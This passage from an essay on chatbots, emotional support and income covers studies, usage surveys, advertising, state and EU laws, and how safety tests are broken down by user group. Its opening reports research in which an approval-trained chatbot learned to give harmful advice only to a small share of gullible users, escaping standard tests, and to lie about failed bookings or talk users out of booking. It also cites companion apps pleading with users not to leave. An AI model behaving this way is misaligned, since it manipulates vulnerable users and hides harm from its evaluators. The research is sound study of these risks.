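The researchers then made only 2% of the users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval, while the other 98% rewarded good advice. They gave the gameable users backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour among the 2% and give everyone else appropriate advice.

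Average results can hide this. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful replies to 90% of gameable users and to nobody else. If 2% of users are gameable, the overall rate of harmful replies is 1.8%. A tester who writes 50 conversations in the style of a typical user will probably find no harmful replies.

When Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the chatbot trained with users of whom 2% were gameable scored about the same as the original model. The tests did not contain the cues that set off the harmful behaviour.

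Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up three quarters of the data, but it improved the chatbot's test scores. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In a travel-booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking instead.

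In the experiment, "gameable" meant gullible or dependent, so the results do not show that such training would target poor people. Poorer users would be at greater risk only if a larger share of them gave approval to harmful replies. In a hypothetical case, 3% of poorer users and 1% of richer users are gameable, and the chatbot again gives harmful replies to 90% of them. Harmful replies then reach 2.7% of poorer users and 0.9% of richer ones. If the groups are the same size, the overall rate is still 1.8%, which does not reveal the threefold difference.

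*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments on public policy, finance and health with people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. It separately measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and how much it changes people's beliefs and behaviour, which helps distinguish a model that rarely uses these tactics from one that uses them with little effect. The experiments do not repeat the test of whether training on approval teaches a model to target a few users.

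*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a model that learns a person's preferences could also learn which emotional appeals work best on them. This is an argument, not an experimental result. There is a little evidence from a real product. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said that memory of past chats sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly. It is unclear whether any commercial chatbot has learned to target its most easily influenced users.

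### Which chatbots richer and poorer people use

Income could affect exposure to manipulation more simply, through people's choice of chatbot. The research group Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed about 5,000 US adults in March and April 2026 about the AI services they had used in the past week. The table shows the household incomes of each service's users.

| Service | Users surveyed | Income under $50,000 | Income $100,000 and over |
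|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 201 | 6% | 80% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 590 | 15% | 64% |
| ChatGPT | 1,611 | 17% | 60% |
| Google Gemini | 1,105 | 20% | 56% |
| Grok | 221 | 22% | 56% |
| Meta AI | 359 | 32% | 37% |
| Character.AI | 39 | 47% | 33% |
| All US adults | | 24% | 50% |

Most of these services have users who are better off than the country as a whole, but Meta AI and Character.AI do not. Dividing each income group's share of a service's users by its share of all adults gives a rough comparison of how likely each group is to use the service. Adults with household incomes under $50,000 were about 0.6 times as likely as those with at least $100,000 to use ChatGPT in a given week, but 1.8 times as likely to use Meta AI and about 3 times as likely to use Character.AI.

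The figure for Character.AI is very uncertain because only 39 of its users took part. The 90% confidence interval for the share with incomes of at least $100,000 runs from 20% to 46%, entirely below the 50% for all adults. Epoch AI did not adjust for age, which may explain some of the difference if Character.AI's users are younger.

The Pew Research Center survey of teenagers provides firmer evidence. *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025) reports which chatbots the teenagers had ever used. The last column below is the share who had used Character.AI divided by the share who had used any chatbot.

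| Household income | Any chatbot | ChatGPT | Character.AI | Character.AI, as a share of chatbot users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $30,000 | 56% | 48% | 15% | 27% |
| $30,000–74,999 | 60% | 53% | 13% | 22% |
| $75,000 and over | 66% | 62% | 7% | 11% |

Teenagers in poorer households are less likely to use chatbots, but those who do are more than twice as likely to have used Character.AI as chatbot users in richer households. The figures are unadjusted, and 16% of Black teenagers had used Character.AI compared with 6% of White teenagers, so some of the difference may reflect race rather than income.

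In the farewell study, 26.5% of Character.AI's replies to a goodbye were manipulative. If every teenager who had used it said goodbye once and got manipulative replies at that rate, about 4 in 100 teenagers from the poorest households would receive one, compared with about 2 in 100 from the richest.

These results support the premise for companion apps more than for chatbots in general. De Freitas and colleagues did not test ChatGPT or Meta AI, so their study can't show whether either pushes engagement less than Character.AI does. Most poorer users use the same general-purpose assistants as richer people. Among adults with incomes under $50,000 in Epoch AI's survey, roughly 15 times as many used ChatGPT as used Character.AI.

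Meta builds its chatbot, Meta AI, into Facebook, which 46% of teenagers in the poorest households use, compared with 27% in the richest. Some may have come across the chatbot while using Facebook for something else, so their use of it may have little to do with seeking comfort.

### Free and paid versions

Richer and poorer people who choose the same chatbot may still use different versions of it, and in ChatGPT the clearest difference is advertising. OpenAI launched ads in February 2026, and its *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that they were available in 89 countries by 21 October. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads To India* reports that when ads reached India in August, they appeared for adults on the free plan and on Go, a cheaper paid plan, while other paid plans stayed free of ads. People who can't afford a more expensive plan therefore see ads.

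OpenAI's rules keep these ads separate from the chatbot's answers. The rules also bar ads beside sensitive topics such as health and mental health, and advertisers can't see users' chats (Gupta, 2026, *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers*). If these rules work as described, someone who talks about depression should not see an ad beside that conversation. A warehouse worker who writes about dreading the next shift might still see one if the system classes the conversation as work-related.

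Advertising gives a company a reason to prolong conversations, because more use creates more chances to show ads. A flat subscription brings in the same amount whether the user sends ten messages a month or a thousand, and each message costs the company money to answer. But the company still needs subscribers to renew, so they still face some pressure to return.

The financial incentive to prolong any one person's use is small so far. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports ad revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year and more than 1 billion weekly users, or less than a dollar per user per year. Ads also help pay for the free version, which matters to people who could not afford a subscription. Researchers would have to compare replies from the free and paid versions to find out whether ads have made the free one more clingy or flattering.

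If a paid plan offers a better model, more memory or higher limits, these could make emotional use safer or riskier. A better model may recognise a crisis more reliably. More memory spares people from repeating painful events, but it could also make sycophancy worse, as OpenAI found in some cases. A message limit might end a conversation that would have kept someone awake late into the night, or cut off someone who badly needs help.

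The differences are easier to see in companion apps. In November 2025, Rauh and colleagues tried Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi, first without paying and then with a subscription. Before they paid, they met several kinds of pressure to watch ads or upgrade:

- HiWaifu played a full-screen video ad every time they opened a chat.
- Paradot announced that it was creating memories, then asked them to upgrade before they could see them.
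- Linky put its daily rewards on the subscription page, so that anyone collecting them also saw the offers.

Users who paid still faced pressure to spend more. All five apps had their own virtual currency, which can make it harder to keep track of real money. Linky also sold random draws of cards, a form of gambling. In three of the apps, reaching a new relationship level with a character could unlock more intimacy.

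This supports the view that companion apps exploit people with money most. A company that earns money from subscriptions and purchases has the most to gain from customers who can keep spending. One man in Chen and Hiniker's study thought $40 was worth paying because his companion seemed to share his experience of autism and helped his mental health. He had decided to leave the app, Kindroid, but went back because the characters' moving faces seemed lifelike.

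Whether richer or poorer subscribers lose more depends on whether the loss is measured in dollars or as a share of income. A subscription of $40 a month would cost 2.4% of an income of $20,000 a year and 0.4% of an income of $120,000. The richer person could buy several and still give up a smaller share of their income. Well-off people may therefore provide most of a company's revenue while poorer subscribers spend a larger share of their income. Neither Rauh and colleagues nor Chen and Hiniker report users' incomes, so their studies can't show who spends most.

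### Manipulation by income

None of the four main studies of manipulation described above examined whether it varied with users' income. Rauh and colleagues tested apps through their own accounts, Williams and colleagues used simulated users, and Chen and Hiniker interviewed too few people for a comparison. De Freitas and colleagues came closest, with more than 3,000 American participants across their experiments, but they report no results by income. The data from Epoch AI and Pew Research Center show which chatbots people use, but not what those chatbots write to them.

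An experiment that compared how richer and poorer people respond to the same reply would measure susceptibility. Testing the third premise would require checking whether poorer people receive more manipulative messages in everyday use. Poorer users might receive more pleas to stay than richer users but respond to them less often, because they have to leave for work and richer users have more free time.

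## What fair safeguards would require

Lawmakers and companies are already choosing safeguards for chatbots. These safeguards can create new inequality, because some work only for people who have money, identity documents or free time.

### Three standards of fairness

People may judge a safeguard's fairness by any of three standards. The same-rule standard requires it to apply to every user in the same way. Equal protection requires it to leave every group equally safe, even if that means treating groups differently. Priority for the worst off gives more weight to benefits for people who have less to begin with.

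Suppose a chatbot detects that a user may be suicidal and shows a message recommending a therapist. A salaried analyst books a session the next morning, but a warehouse worker who can't afford one closes the message and is no safer than before. The invented figures below compare this message with three alternatives.

| What the message offers | Reach help within a week, of 100 who can't pay | Of 100 who can pay | Gap |
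|---|---|---|---|
| A therapist's details | 10 | 60 | 50 |
| A free hotline number | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Both | 30 | 65 | 35 |
| Both, plus free appointments for those who can't pay | 55 | 65 | 10 |

Under the same-rule standard, any message is acceptable if it goes to everyone, so the standard gives no reason to prefer the hotline to the therapist's details. It seems to count against the free appointments, though a defender could reply that the same rule still applies to everyone, since anyone who can't pay gets one free.

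Strict equal protection favours sending the hotline number alone, because that leaves no gap between the two groups. But both groups would do better if they received the therapist's details as well. Philosophers call this problem levelling down, and it is a good reason not to judge a safeguard only by the gap it leaves. Giving priority to the worst off favours the free appointments or, if nobody will pay for them, sending both the number and the therapist's details.

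Giving priority to the worst off is also difficult, because it requires deciding who they are. If the analyst is planning suicide and the worker has had a bad week, the analyst needs help first, whatever their salaries. Money matters here mainly because it affects what happens after the message appears.

### What the law requires in December 2026

Of the laws described here, only the European Union's AI Act refers to people's economic circumstances. Article 5(1)(b), as quoted by the law firm Wiggin, bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to "age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". The ban applies only if the system has the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Because the ban covers effects as well as aims, a regulator doesn't have to prove that a company meant to exploit anyone.

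The ban took effect on 2 February 2025 and carries fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to Evans and Nance's *Prohibited Practices under the AI Act*. Two days later the European Commission published guidelines on it. One of their examples is a system that aims ads for predatory financial products at people in low-income postcodes who are in dire financial trouble (Inside Privacy, *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*). Another is a system that uses unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play.

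A companion app could break this rule. Suppose it learns from a user's messages that she faces eviction, and the character she confides in recommends a high-interest loan. Her vulnerability is economic, she takes a loan she would otherwise have refused, and the debt harms her.

An app whose characters beg every user to stay is a harder case. It exploits loneliness, which rich people feel too, and in experiments by De Freitas and colleagues the most effective reply kept people only about 80 seconds longer than a neutral farewell. One such delay is hardly significant harm, but months of them might be. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that psychological harm counts under the guidelines, and that cumulative effects, duration and the person's vulnerability are relevant to whether harm is significant. Article 5(1)(a), which bans harmful manipulation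 whatever the target's circumstances, fits this case better.

American rules on chatbots come mostly from the states. Twelve states had passed some form of chatbot safety law by July 2026, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) forbids companies to offer a companion chatbot unless they maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. These requirements apply to users of any age, while a few others apply only to users the company knows are minors.

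The text never mentions income, but one provision should help people with low incomes. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. They can also recover reasonable attorney's fees, so a lawyer may take the case of a client who cannot pay.

New York's AI companion law, *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), also requires referrals to crisis services. Only the state's attorney general enforces it, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Enforcement costs users nothing, but they depend on the attorney general to choose which cases to pursue.

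Both states added stricter rules for minors in 2026. California's governor signed SB 1119 on 10 September. It is also called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after receiving tips from ChatGPT (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). New York's governor signed *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026) on 28 October, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It bans twelve kinds of chatbot behaviour with minors, including emotional appeals, flattery and encouragement to keep secrets.

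The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* instead allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy and bars them from letting AI communicate with clients therapeutically. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. The Act mentions insurance only when describing paperwork that AI may process.

Federal bills on companion chatbots are still pending. The House approved a children's online safety package on 29 June 2026, but its differences from Senate bills left the outcome unclear, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). A Senate committee later advanced four proposals of its own, some covering chatbots, and Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators had called the House package "toothless".

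The SAFE KIDS Act, from Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff, comes closest to addressing dependence. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes it as a response to children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support. A bill from Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted would require parental safeguards and prohibit romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

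| Law or bill | Whom it protects | Does it address income? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | People vulnerable through age, disability or a social or economic situation | Yes |
| California SB 243 | All users of companion chatbots, with extra rules for known minors | No |
| California SB 1119 | Children | Not in its sponsors' summary |
| New York's companion law | All users of AI companions | No |
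| New York S. 9051-B | Minors | No |
| Illinois's Act | People seeking therapy | No |
| Federal bills | Mainly children | Not among their stated aims |

New York's companion law may not protect adults who confide in a general-purpose chatbot. It covers only systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship, and it exempts those that companies design and market mainly for efficiency, research or technical help. A company could argue that its general-purpose assistant is exempt. S. 9051-B closes this gap for minors by covering almost any chatbot that holds an ongoing conversation. SB 243 probably covers general-purpose assistants too, since it applies to systems capable of meeting a user's social needs and exempts only those with narrow uses, such as customer service.

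These definitions matter a great deal to poorer adults, because far more of them use ChatGPT than Character.AI. Technology companies also lobby over the definitions. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that they have tried to word state rules to exempt some of their key products.

Older laws can fill some of the gaps. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under their consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

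### Safeguards inside the conversation

Users don't have to do anything to benefit from a rule about how the chatbot behaves. If a company stops its chatbot from pleading with users not to leave, the worker and the analyst both benefit without needing money or spare time. Applying this kind of rule to everyone therefore protects everyone almost equally.

Safeguards are fair only if they are in every version of the product. A company that put its gentlest settings in a paid plan would be charging for safety. Protective default settings, which apply until someone changes them, could turn off messages that invite people back and stop characters from making users feel guilty about leaving.

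Safeguards could harm poorer users indirectly. If people spent less time on a free chatbot, the company would earn less from ads and might cut back the free version. That risk looks small for ChatGPT. Its ads bring in less than a dollar per user per year, so a 10% fall in ad revenue would cost the company less than ten cents per user. But a small companion app that earns most of its money from ads might have to start charging users or shut down.

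Break reminders are easy to implement, but the current ones come too late for most people. New York's companion law requires a notice that the user is not talking to a human at the start of an interaction (though no more than once a day) and then at least every three hours. For known minors, SB 243 requires a three-hour reminder that also suggests taking a break. In the OpenAI–MIT trial, the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day. The worker's forty-minute chats would also end well before a three-hour reminder.

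A reminder after thirty minutes would reach the worker, but its value would depend on what the person could do instead. The analyst can call a friend, while the worker, at four in the morning, can only stop talking. SB 1119 goes further for children by imposing time limits, which could end the only conversation a distressed teenager was having that night.

Limits on companion behaviour probably protect poorer teenagers most, because they are more likely to have used Character.AI. New York's ban on chatbots making emotional appeals or discouraging users from seeking professional help takes nothing useful away from anyone. Its memory rule does take away something useful, because it stops chatbots from using information about a minor's health, wellbeing or personal matters that was acquired more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session.

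The rule keeps a company from using old confessions to deepen a user's attachment. But suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot on Monday that she has started cutting herself and writes on Wednesday that things are worse. The chatbot would have to respond on Wednesday without using what she said on Monday. This loss is greater for a girl who has no therapist to remember what she said. An exception for signs of danger would prevent most of it. California's approach is more flexible because it limits long-term memory by default but lets a parent change the setting.

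The wording of New York's bans may also lead companies to make their chatbots colder than they need to be. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told LaCasse that it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. A company worried about penalties of $25,000 per violation might stop its chatbot from asking a crying teenager how she feels.

### Safeguards that depend on what the user has

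Age checks most burden adults without a driving licence or passport, who may be unable to prove their age. Poorer adults have less reason to pay for such documents, which they seldom use. Under S. 9051-B, a company may take a user's word about their age only if the user claims to be a minor. An adult who can't pass a check gets the restricted chatbot, which doesn't remember earlier sessions.

To limit this problem, the law requires companies to offer more than one method, use the information only to check age, and then delete it. LaCasse reports that one method must work without government identification, but the text also lets companies meet this requirement with a method that uses such identification, provided the user stays anonymous to the company. That protects privacy but doesn't help people who have no documents.

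California instead relies on a signal that gives the chatbot the user's age bracket, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. This avoids repeated document checks, but a child using a parent's phone could appear to be an adult. Low-income families are probably more likely to share phones.

Parental controls require time, confidence with software and often a good command of English. A parent working two jobs may not have the time. Lecher reports that when the governor of California signed SB 1119, he said parents "can't compete with the algorithms". That applies to parents of any income, but a parent who is home in the evening has a better chance of supervising a child's use of AI.

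Much depends on the default setting, which applies when a parent does nothing. In an invented example, 30 of 100 poorer parents and 60 of 100 richer parents have time to open the settings. The default would then stay in place for at least 70 of the poorer parents and 40 of the richer ones.

| Starting point | Poorer children protected | Richer children protected |
|---|---|---|
| Controls off, and every parent who opens the settings turns them on | 30 | 60 |
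| Controls on, and a third of parents who open the settings turn them off | 90 | 80 |

The same controls favour richer children when parents must turn them on and poorer children when they are on by default. SB 1119 takes the second approach. Its defaults turn off notifications and limit time and memory, and only a parent can change them. This protects the children of busy parents, but it also holds them to a time limit that a parent with more time might have relaxed for good reason.

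Alerts to parents also depend on a family's resources. SB 1119 requires companies to notify a parent when there is a credible threat that a child will imminently self-harm, or when the company knows the child has done so. A California Legislature analysis of an earlier version described alerts within 12 hours, and only if the child's account was linked to a parent's. Linking accounts takes time and skill, as other controls do. A parent without insurance who receives an alert may not be able to pay for the care the child needs.

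Referral to human help is the safeguard that depends most directly on whether users can afford it. SB 243 and New York's companion law reduce this problem by specifying crisis lines, which are free, rather than therapists. A crisis line can help someone through an immediate crisis, but it doesn't replace regular treatment.

Telling some users to seek professional help sends them back to the queue for a service they had already tried. In the Mental Health UK poll, 24% of people who had used chatbots for mental health support gave long waiting times as a reason. A chatbot would help more by giving a free helpline and a low-cost clinic with its opening hours, and by continuing the conversation while the user waits. Continuing also has dangers. In the same poll, 11% of users said a chatbot had given them harmful information about suicide, while 21% said one had given them useful information about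 managing suicidal thoughts.

From July 2027, California will require companies to report each year how many crisis referral notices they issued. The reports cannot include personal information about users, which protects their privacy. But the figures will not show who benefits, because they count notices issued rather than people who reached help.

Users often have to protect their own privacy. Refoua and colleagues advise people to read a chatbot's privacy policy before sharing anything sensitive, remove names and identifying details, and assume that conversations are not confidential. This advice is sensible, but it is easier to follow for people who read legal documents at work. It also requires people to edit what they disclose while they are distressed.

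A leak may do more harm to people with little money. A user who writes about unpaid rent, undeclared work or a benefits claim could lose a home or an income if the chat reached a landlord or an official. Strong privacy by default would protect that user without requiring them to read anything. SB 1119 restricts targeted advertising in children's chats, and the same safeguard makes sense for adults.

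### Protecting everyone or finding the vulnerable

If poorer users need more protection, a company could try to identify them from a postcode, a cheap phone, the time of day or what they write, and adjust the chatbot for them. But such guesses would often be wrong. If 200 of 1,000 users have low incomes, a program that correctly flags 80% of them but also flags 10% of everyone else would miss 40 low-income users and wrongly flag 80 others.

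| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 200 users with low incomes | 160 | 40 |
| 800 other users | 80 | 720 |

A third of the 240 flagged users don't have low incomes, and 40 people who need the extra protection don't get it. The company now also holds a list of people who are probably poor. Predatory lenders would want that list, and the Commission's example of ads aimed at low-income postcodes shows how someone could misuse it. Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting an economic vulnerability but doesn't, by itself, forbid a company from inferring one.

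Stigma would remain even if the chatbot made no mistakes. A user who discovered that it had become more cautious because it classed them as poor could reasonably feel insulted. Some might hide their money troubles to get the ordinary version back, and without that information the chatbot could recommend therapists they can't afford.

Universal defaults avoid these problems, but they also restrict people who don't need them. That matters little for a ban on guilt-inducing farewells but more for a time limit. Universal defaults also can't make up for the lack of a therapist, so equal protection still requires extra help for people who can't afford one.

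The extra help can depend on what users choose to disclose. A crisis message could include an option to see only free services, without storing the user's choice. If someone writes "I can't afford a therapist," the chatbot can suggest a free clinic based on that sentence alone. This is a form of targeting, but it doesn't require profiling users or keeping a list of them.

### Paternalism and access

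Critics can object that protecting people because they are poor is paternalistic, meaning it overrides adults' choices for their own good. A warehouse worker who values a warm, chatty companion after a night shift is no less able to judge its worth than an analyst. A rule that gave the worker a colder companion because of low income would treat poverty as a lack of judgement.

A related objection is that safeguards can limit access. Lecher reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, urged California's governor to veto a separate bill on addictive social media, arguing that it would cut young people off from "essential information and experiences". In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) makes a similar case against age verification and blanket bans on chatbots, preferring parental controls and safeguards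 aimed at documented harms. Neither argument is about income, but both apply more strongly to people with few alternatives. Parental controls, though, suit families with time, as already described.

Under Illinois's law, residents who can't afford a therapist could lose access to the kind of chatbot that has done well in trials but keep ChatGPT, for which the evidence is thinner. A company that offered the public a purpose-built therapy chatbot would probably break the law, while a general-purpose chatbot may well remain available because the law exempts self-help material that doesn't claim to provide therapy. The law's supporters can answer that most therapy chatbots haven't been tested in trials, and that residents can't easily tell which have. Allowing products that had passed independent tests would meet both concerns.

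Public opinion can't settle how far to restrict chatbots. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them* (Yam, 2026) reports that more Americans say chatbots hurt than help people who use them for social and mental health support. But only about a tenth of US adults use chatbots for emotional support, and the views of everyone else may reflect news reports more than experience.

Strong defaults that are easy to change are the best reply to both objections. Every adult would start with quiet notifications, plain farewells and limited memory, and anyone could change these in a few taps without giving a reason. The worker could then have the warm companion without anyone needing to know their income.

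If protections are easy to change, people who are already dependent may be the first to switch them off, and a chatbot might encourage them to. It would help to bar the chatbot from suggesting that users loosen a protection, and to delay changes made late at night until the next day. Adults could still make the changes they wanted.

Users should not be able to turn off crisis referral or protection against hidden manipulation. A person may disable crisis referral while feeling well and need it later. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the EU's bans on manipulation and exploitation aim to preserve people's ability to make their own decisions. Such a ban is not paternalistic, because it stops a company from interfering with a user's choice. A sensible rule would still allow an adult to knowingly ask for a clingy character in a role-play.

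### Paying for human care

None of these safeguards gives the worker a therapist. Mental Health UK's principles for technology state that people "must always have the option to speak with a professional". The worker, who sleeps during the day, has that option only if someone pays for it and a professional is available at other hours.

Safeguards should therefore include funding for care. In the invented crisis example, adding free appointments raised the number of people who reached help from 30 to 55 out of every 100 who can't pay. Such funding would also reduce the risk of two-tier care. Yet the American state laws mostly regulate chatbots rather than the supply of care. Illinois's Act reserves therapy for licensed professionals but doesn't fund it. Its exemptions for peer support and religious counselling do at least preserve two kinds of human help that are often free.

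New York's companion law comes closest to funding care, because penalties go into a suicide prevention fund. A company that broke the law every day for a year and paid the maximum penalty would add about $5.5 million to the fund. At an assumed $150 a session, that would buy roughly 36,500 sessions, or a course of twelve for about 3,000 people. But if every company complied, the fund would receive nothing from penalties, although just as many people would need care.

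A levy on chatbot companies' revenue would provide steadier funding, though companies might recover the money by raising prices or showing more ads in their free versions. General taxation would avoid that and spread the cost more widely, but funding for therapy would compete with all other public spending. Either way, training therapists takes years, whereas a company can change a default in its next update. Poorer users need the better defaults in the meantime, but a legislature that adopts them would still have to address the shortage of care.

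## How to test whether chatbots are equally safe for different groups

A company can give every user the same safeguards without knowing whether they work equally well for everyone. Disaggregated evaluation means reporting a system's test results separately for each group of users instead of as one average. Several research teams and at least one large developer now test how chatbots respond to emotional messages. Some compare teenagers with adults, but they don't break down their main results by income, education or class.

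### How an average hides a bad result

In the invented example below, a company tests its chatbot on 1,000 conversations before and after an update. The conversations come from 800 better-off users and 200 poorer ones. A conversation counts as a failure if the chatbot encourages unhealthy dependence.

| | Better-off users | Poorer users | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 24 of 800 (3.0%) | 6 of 200 (3.0%) | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) |
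| After the update | 10 of 800 (1.3%) | 14 of 200 (7.0%) | 24 of 1,000 (2.4%) |

The overall failure rate falls by a fifth, so a team that looked only at that rate would release the update, even though the rate for poorer users more than doubles.

An overall failure rate of 2.4% is realistic for a test of this kind. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that a new version of ChatGPT's default model scored 0.976 on a test of emotional reliance, up from 0.507 for the previous version. The new score means that 2.4% of the model's replies broke the company's rules. OpenAI published one figure for all users, so outsiders can't tell whether the remaining failures were concentrated in any group.

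The smaller the group, the less it affects the average. When Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot on simulated users, 2% of whom were easy to manipulate, standard tests missed the harm.

Scores based on individual messages can also hide failures concentrated in a few conversations. For its newer tests with simulated users, OpenAI reports the share of the chatbot's messages that follow its rules. If a chatbot sends 20 messages in each of 100 conversations, it scores 99% whether it fails once in each of 20 conversations or in every message of a single conversation. The second pattern could mean that one kind of user gets consistently harmful replies. Reporting the share of conversations with at least one failure, and the share with many, would distinguish the two patterns.

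### What the current tests measure

The simplest tests use a single message. For *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) used 53 detailed Reddit posts about AI companionship to identify behaviours such as naming the chatbot or preferring it to people. Language models then wrote 368 prompts covering 31 of these behaviours. Four models answered each prompt once, and a fifth model rated how far each answer encouraged companionship or maintained boundaries, for example by suggesting that the user talk to a friend.

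In tests by Kaffee and colleagues, all four models encouraged companionship more than they maintained boundaries. The researchers conclude that boundaries weakened as users became more vulnerable, though the models differed. Claude Sonnet 4 set few boundaries in response to prompts about loneliness, grief or therapy, while OpenAI's o3-mini set more. The study compared results by type of message, not by type of person.

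A single reply also can't show how a chatbot responds as a user becomes more attached. In *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) had one language model play a user who grew steadily more attached to a chatbot over up to 12 exchanges. They ran 800 conversations across eight models that consumers could use for free in April 2026. Two other models judged each reply, scoring it from 0 (maintains boundaries) to 3 (actively encourages attachment). The main judge's average scores ranged from 0.14 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.99 for an older version of Grok.

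The simulated user was one of four characters: a computer science student, a fiction writer, a lawyer or a recently widowed retiree. The choice of character explained only about 3% of the variation left after accounting for the model and the type of pressure. Singh and colleagues do not treat this as proof that the user's identity makes no difference, because the variation exceeded the limit they had set in advance. The characters also differed in age, gender, occupation and reason for chatting, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of social position.

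Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) provide the closest template for a test by income in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*. They combined 26 earlier benchmarks into 809 measures, such as whether a chatbot encourages human relationships. For each measure, they wrote teenage and adult versions of three scenarios and ran them on ten models, giving 48,540 conversations of six exchanges each. The models showed the desired behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided the harmful ones in only 53.1%. The same method could compare low-income and high-income users.

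OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports separate tests for users under 18 in six areas, including emotional reliance, and the model improved on its predecessor in all six. Under the company's rules, the model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships for either adults or teenagers. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 lists a "First-Person Fairness Evaluation" in its chapter on bias, but its published scores for emotional reliance are not broken down by income or education.

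| Test | Length of conversation | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| Kaffee and colleagues | One message | None |
| Singh and colleagues | Up to 12 exchanges | Four characters |
| Archiwaranguprok and colleagues | Six exchanges | Teenagers and adults |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Extended | Under-18s, in separate tests |

Another gap is that neither Kaffee and colleagues nor Singh and colleagues tested Character.AI or Meta AI, the two services whose users had the lowest incomes in Epoch AI's survey. Both teams tested general-purpose models. Even a perfect score on these benchmarks would therefore be weak evidence about the safety of some of the products that poorer people are most likely to use.

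### How people of different status write to chatbots

Separate results for each group are needed only if chatbots have some way to treat groups differently. Few users state their income, but their messages may reveal it. In *The AI Gap*, Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2025) surveyed 1,000 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, grouped them by their place on the MacArthur ladder of social status, and collected 6,482 prompts that participants said they had sent to chatbots.

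| | Rungs 1–3 | Rungs 4–7 | Rungs 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average words per prompt | 27.0 | 22.3 | 18.4 |
| Concreteness, from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete) | 2.66 | 2.63 | 2.57 |
| Prompts with phatic expressions | 6.3% | 5.1% | 4.3% |
| Prompts with metaphorical language | 25.1% | 23.7% | 23.5% |
| Prompts with jargon | 3.3% | 4.2% | 4.9% |

Prompts from the lowest group were about 50% longer than those from the highest, and the highest group used more abstract words. Both differences were statistically significant, though the second was small. People of lower status also used more phatic expressions (purely social phrases such as "hi") and more verbs that treat the chatbot like a person, such as "write" rather than "generate", but neither difference was statistically significant. The paper's summary nonetheless presents this as a finding that people of lower status humanise chatbots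 more.

A person's subject matter may reveal their socioeconomic group more than their writing style does. All three groups asked about mental health, but their questions about money differed. One person in the lowest group asked how to reduce a debt, while someone in the highest asked how long to invest for. A simple program that looked only at which words appeared predicted a writer's group with a score of 39 out of 100, compared with 25 for always guessing the most common group. Its predictions from a single prompt were still poor, but a nightly conversation about rent and shifts would give a chatbot much more evidence.

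The survey has weaknesses for studying emotional support. Participants chose which prompts to share, and they may have left out the most painful ones or made some up. They were also paid members of an online panel, and the comparisons did not adjust for age.

Bassignana and colleagues also warn that benchmarks in general may lead developers to improve the uses that matter most to better-off people, because those uses are easier to measure. People of higher status more often used chatbots for summarising, coding and mathematics, where a tester can usually check the answer, while people of lower status more often used them for brainstorming and general conversation, which are harder to score.

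### Whether chatbots respond differently

Research on whether language software works equally well for different groups predates research on its use for emotional support. Bassignana and colleagues cite an earlier study of film and television dialogue, which found that language software's performance varied with speakers' social class. Other studies found differences by race and native language. These results make unequal emotional support plausible, but the studies didn't measure it. A program might misinterpret an accent or dialect but still recognise distress, or interpret the dialect correctly but offer its speakers less comfort.

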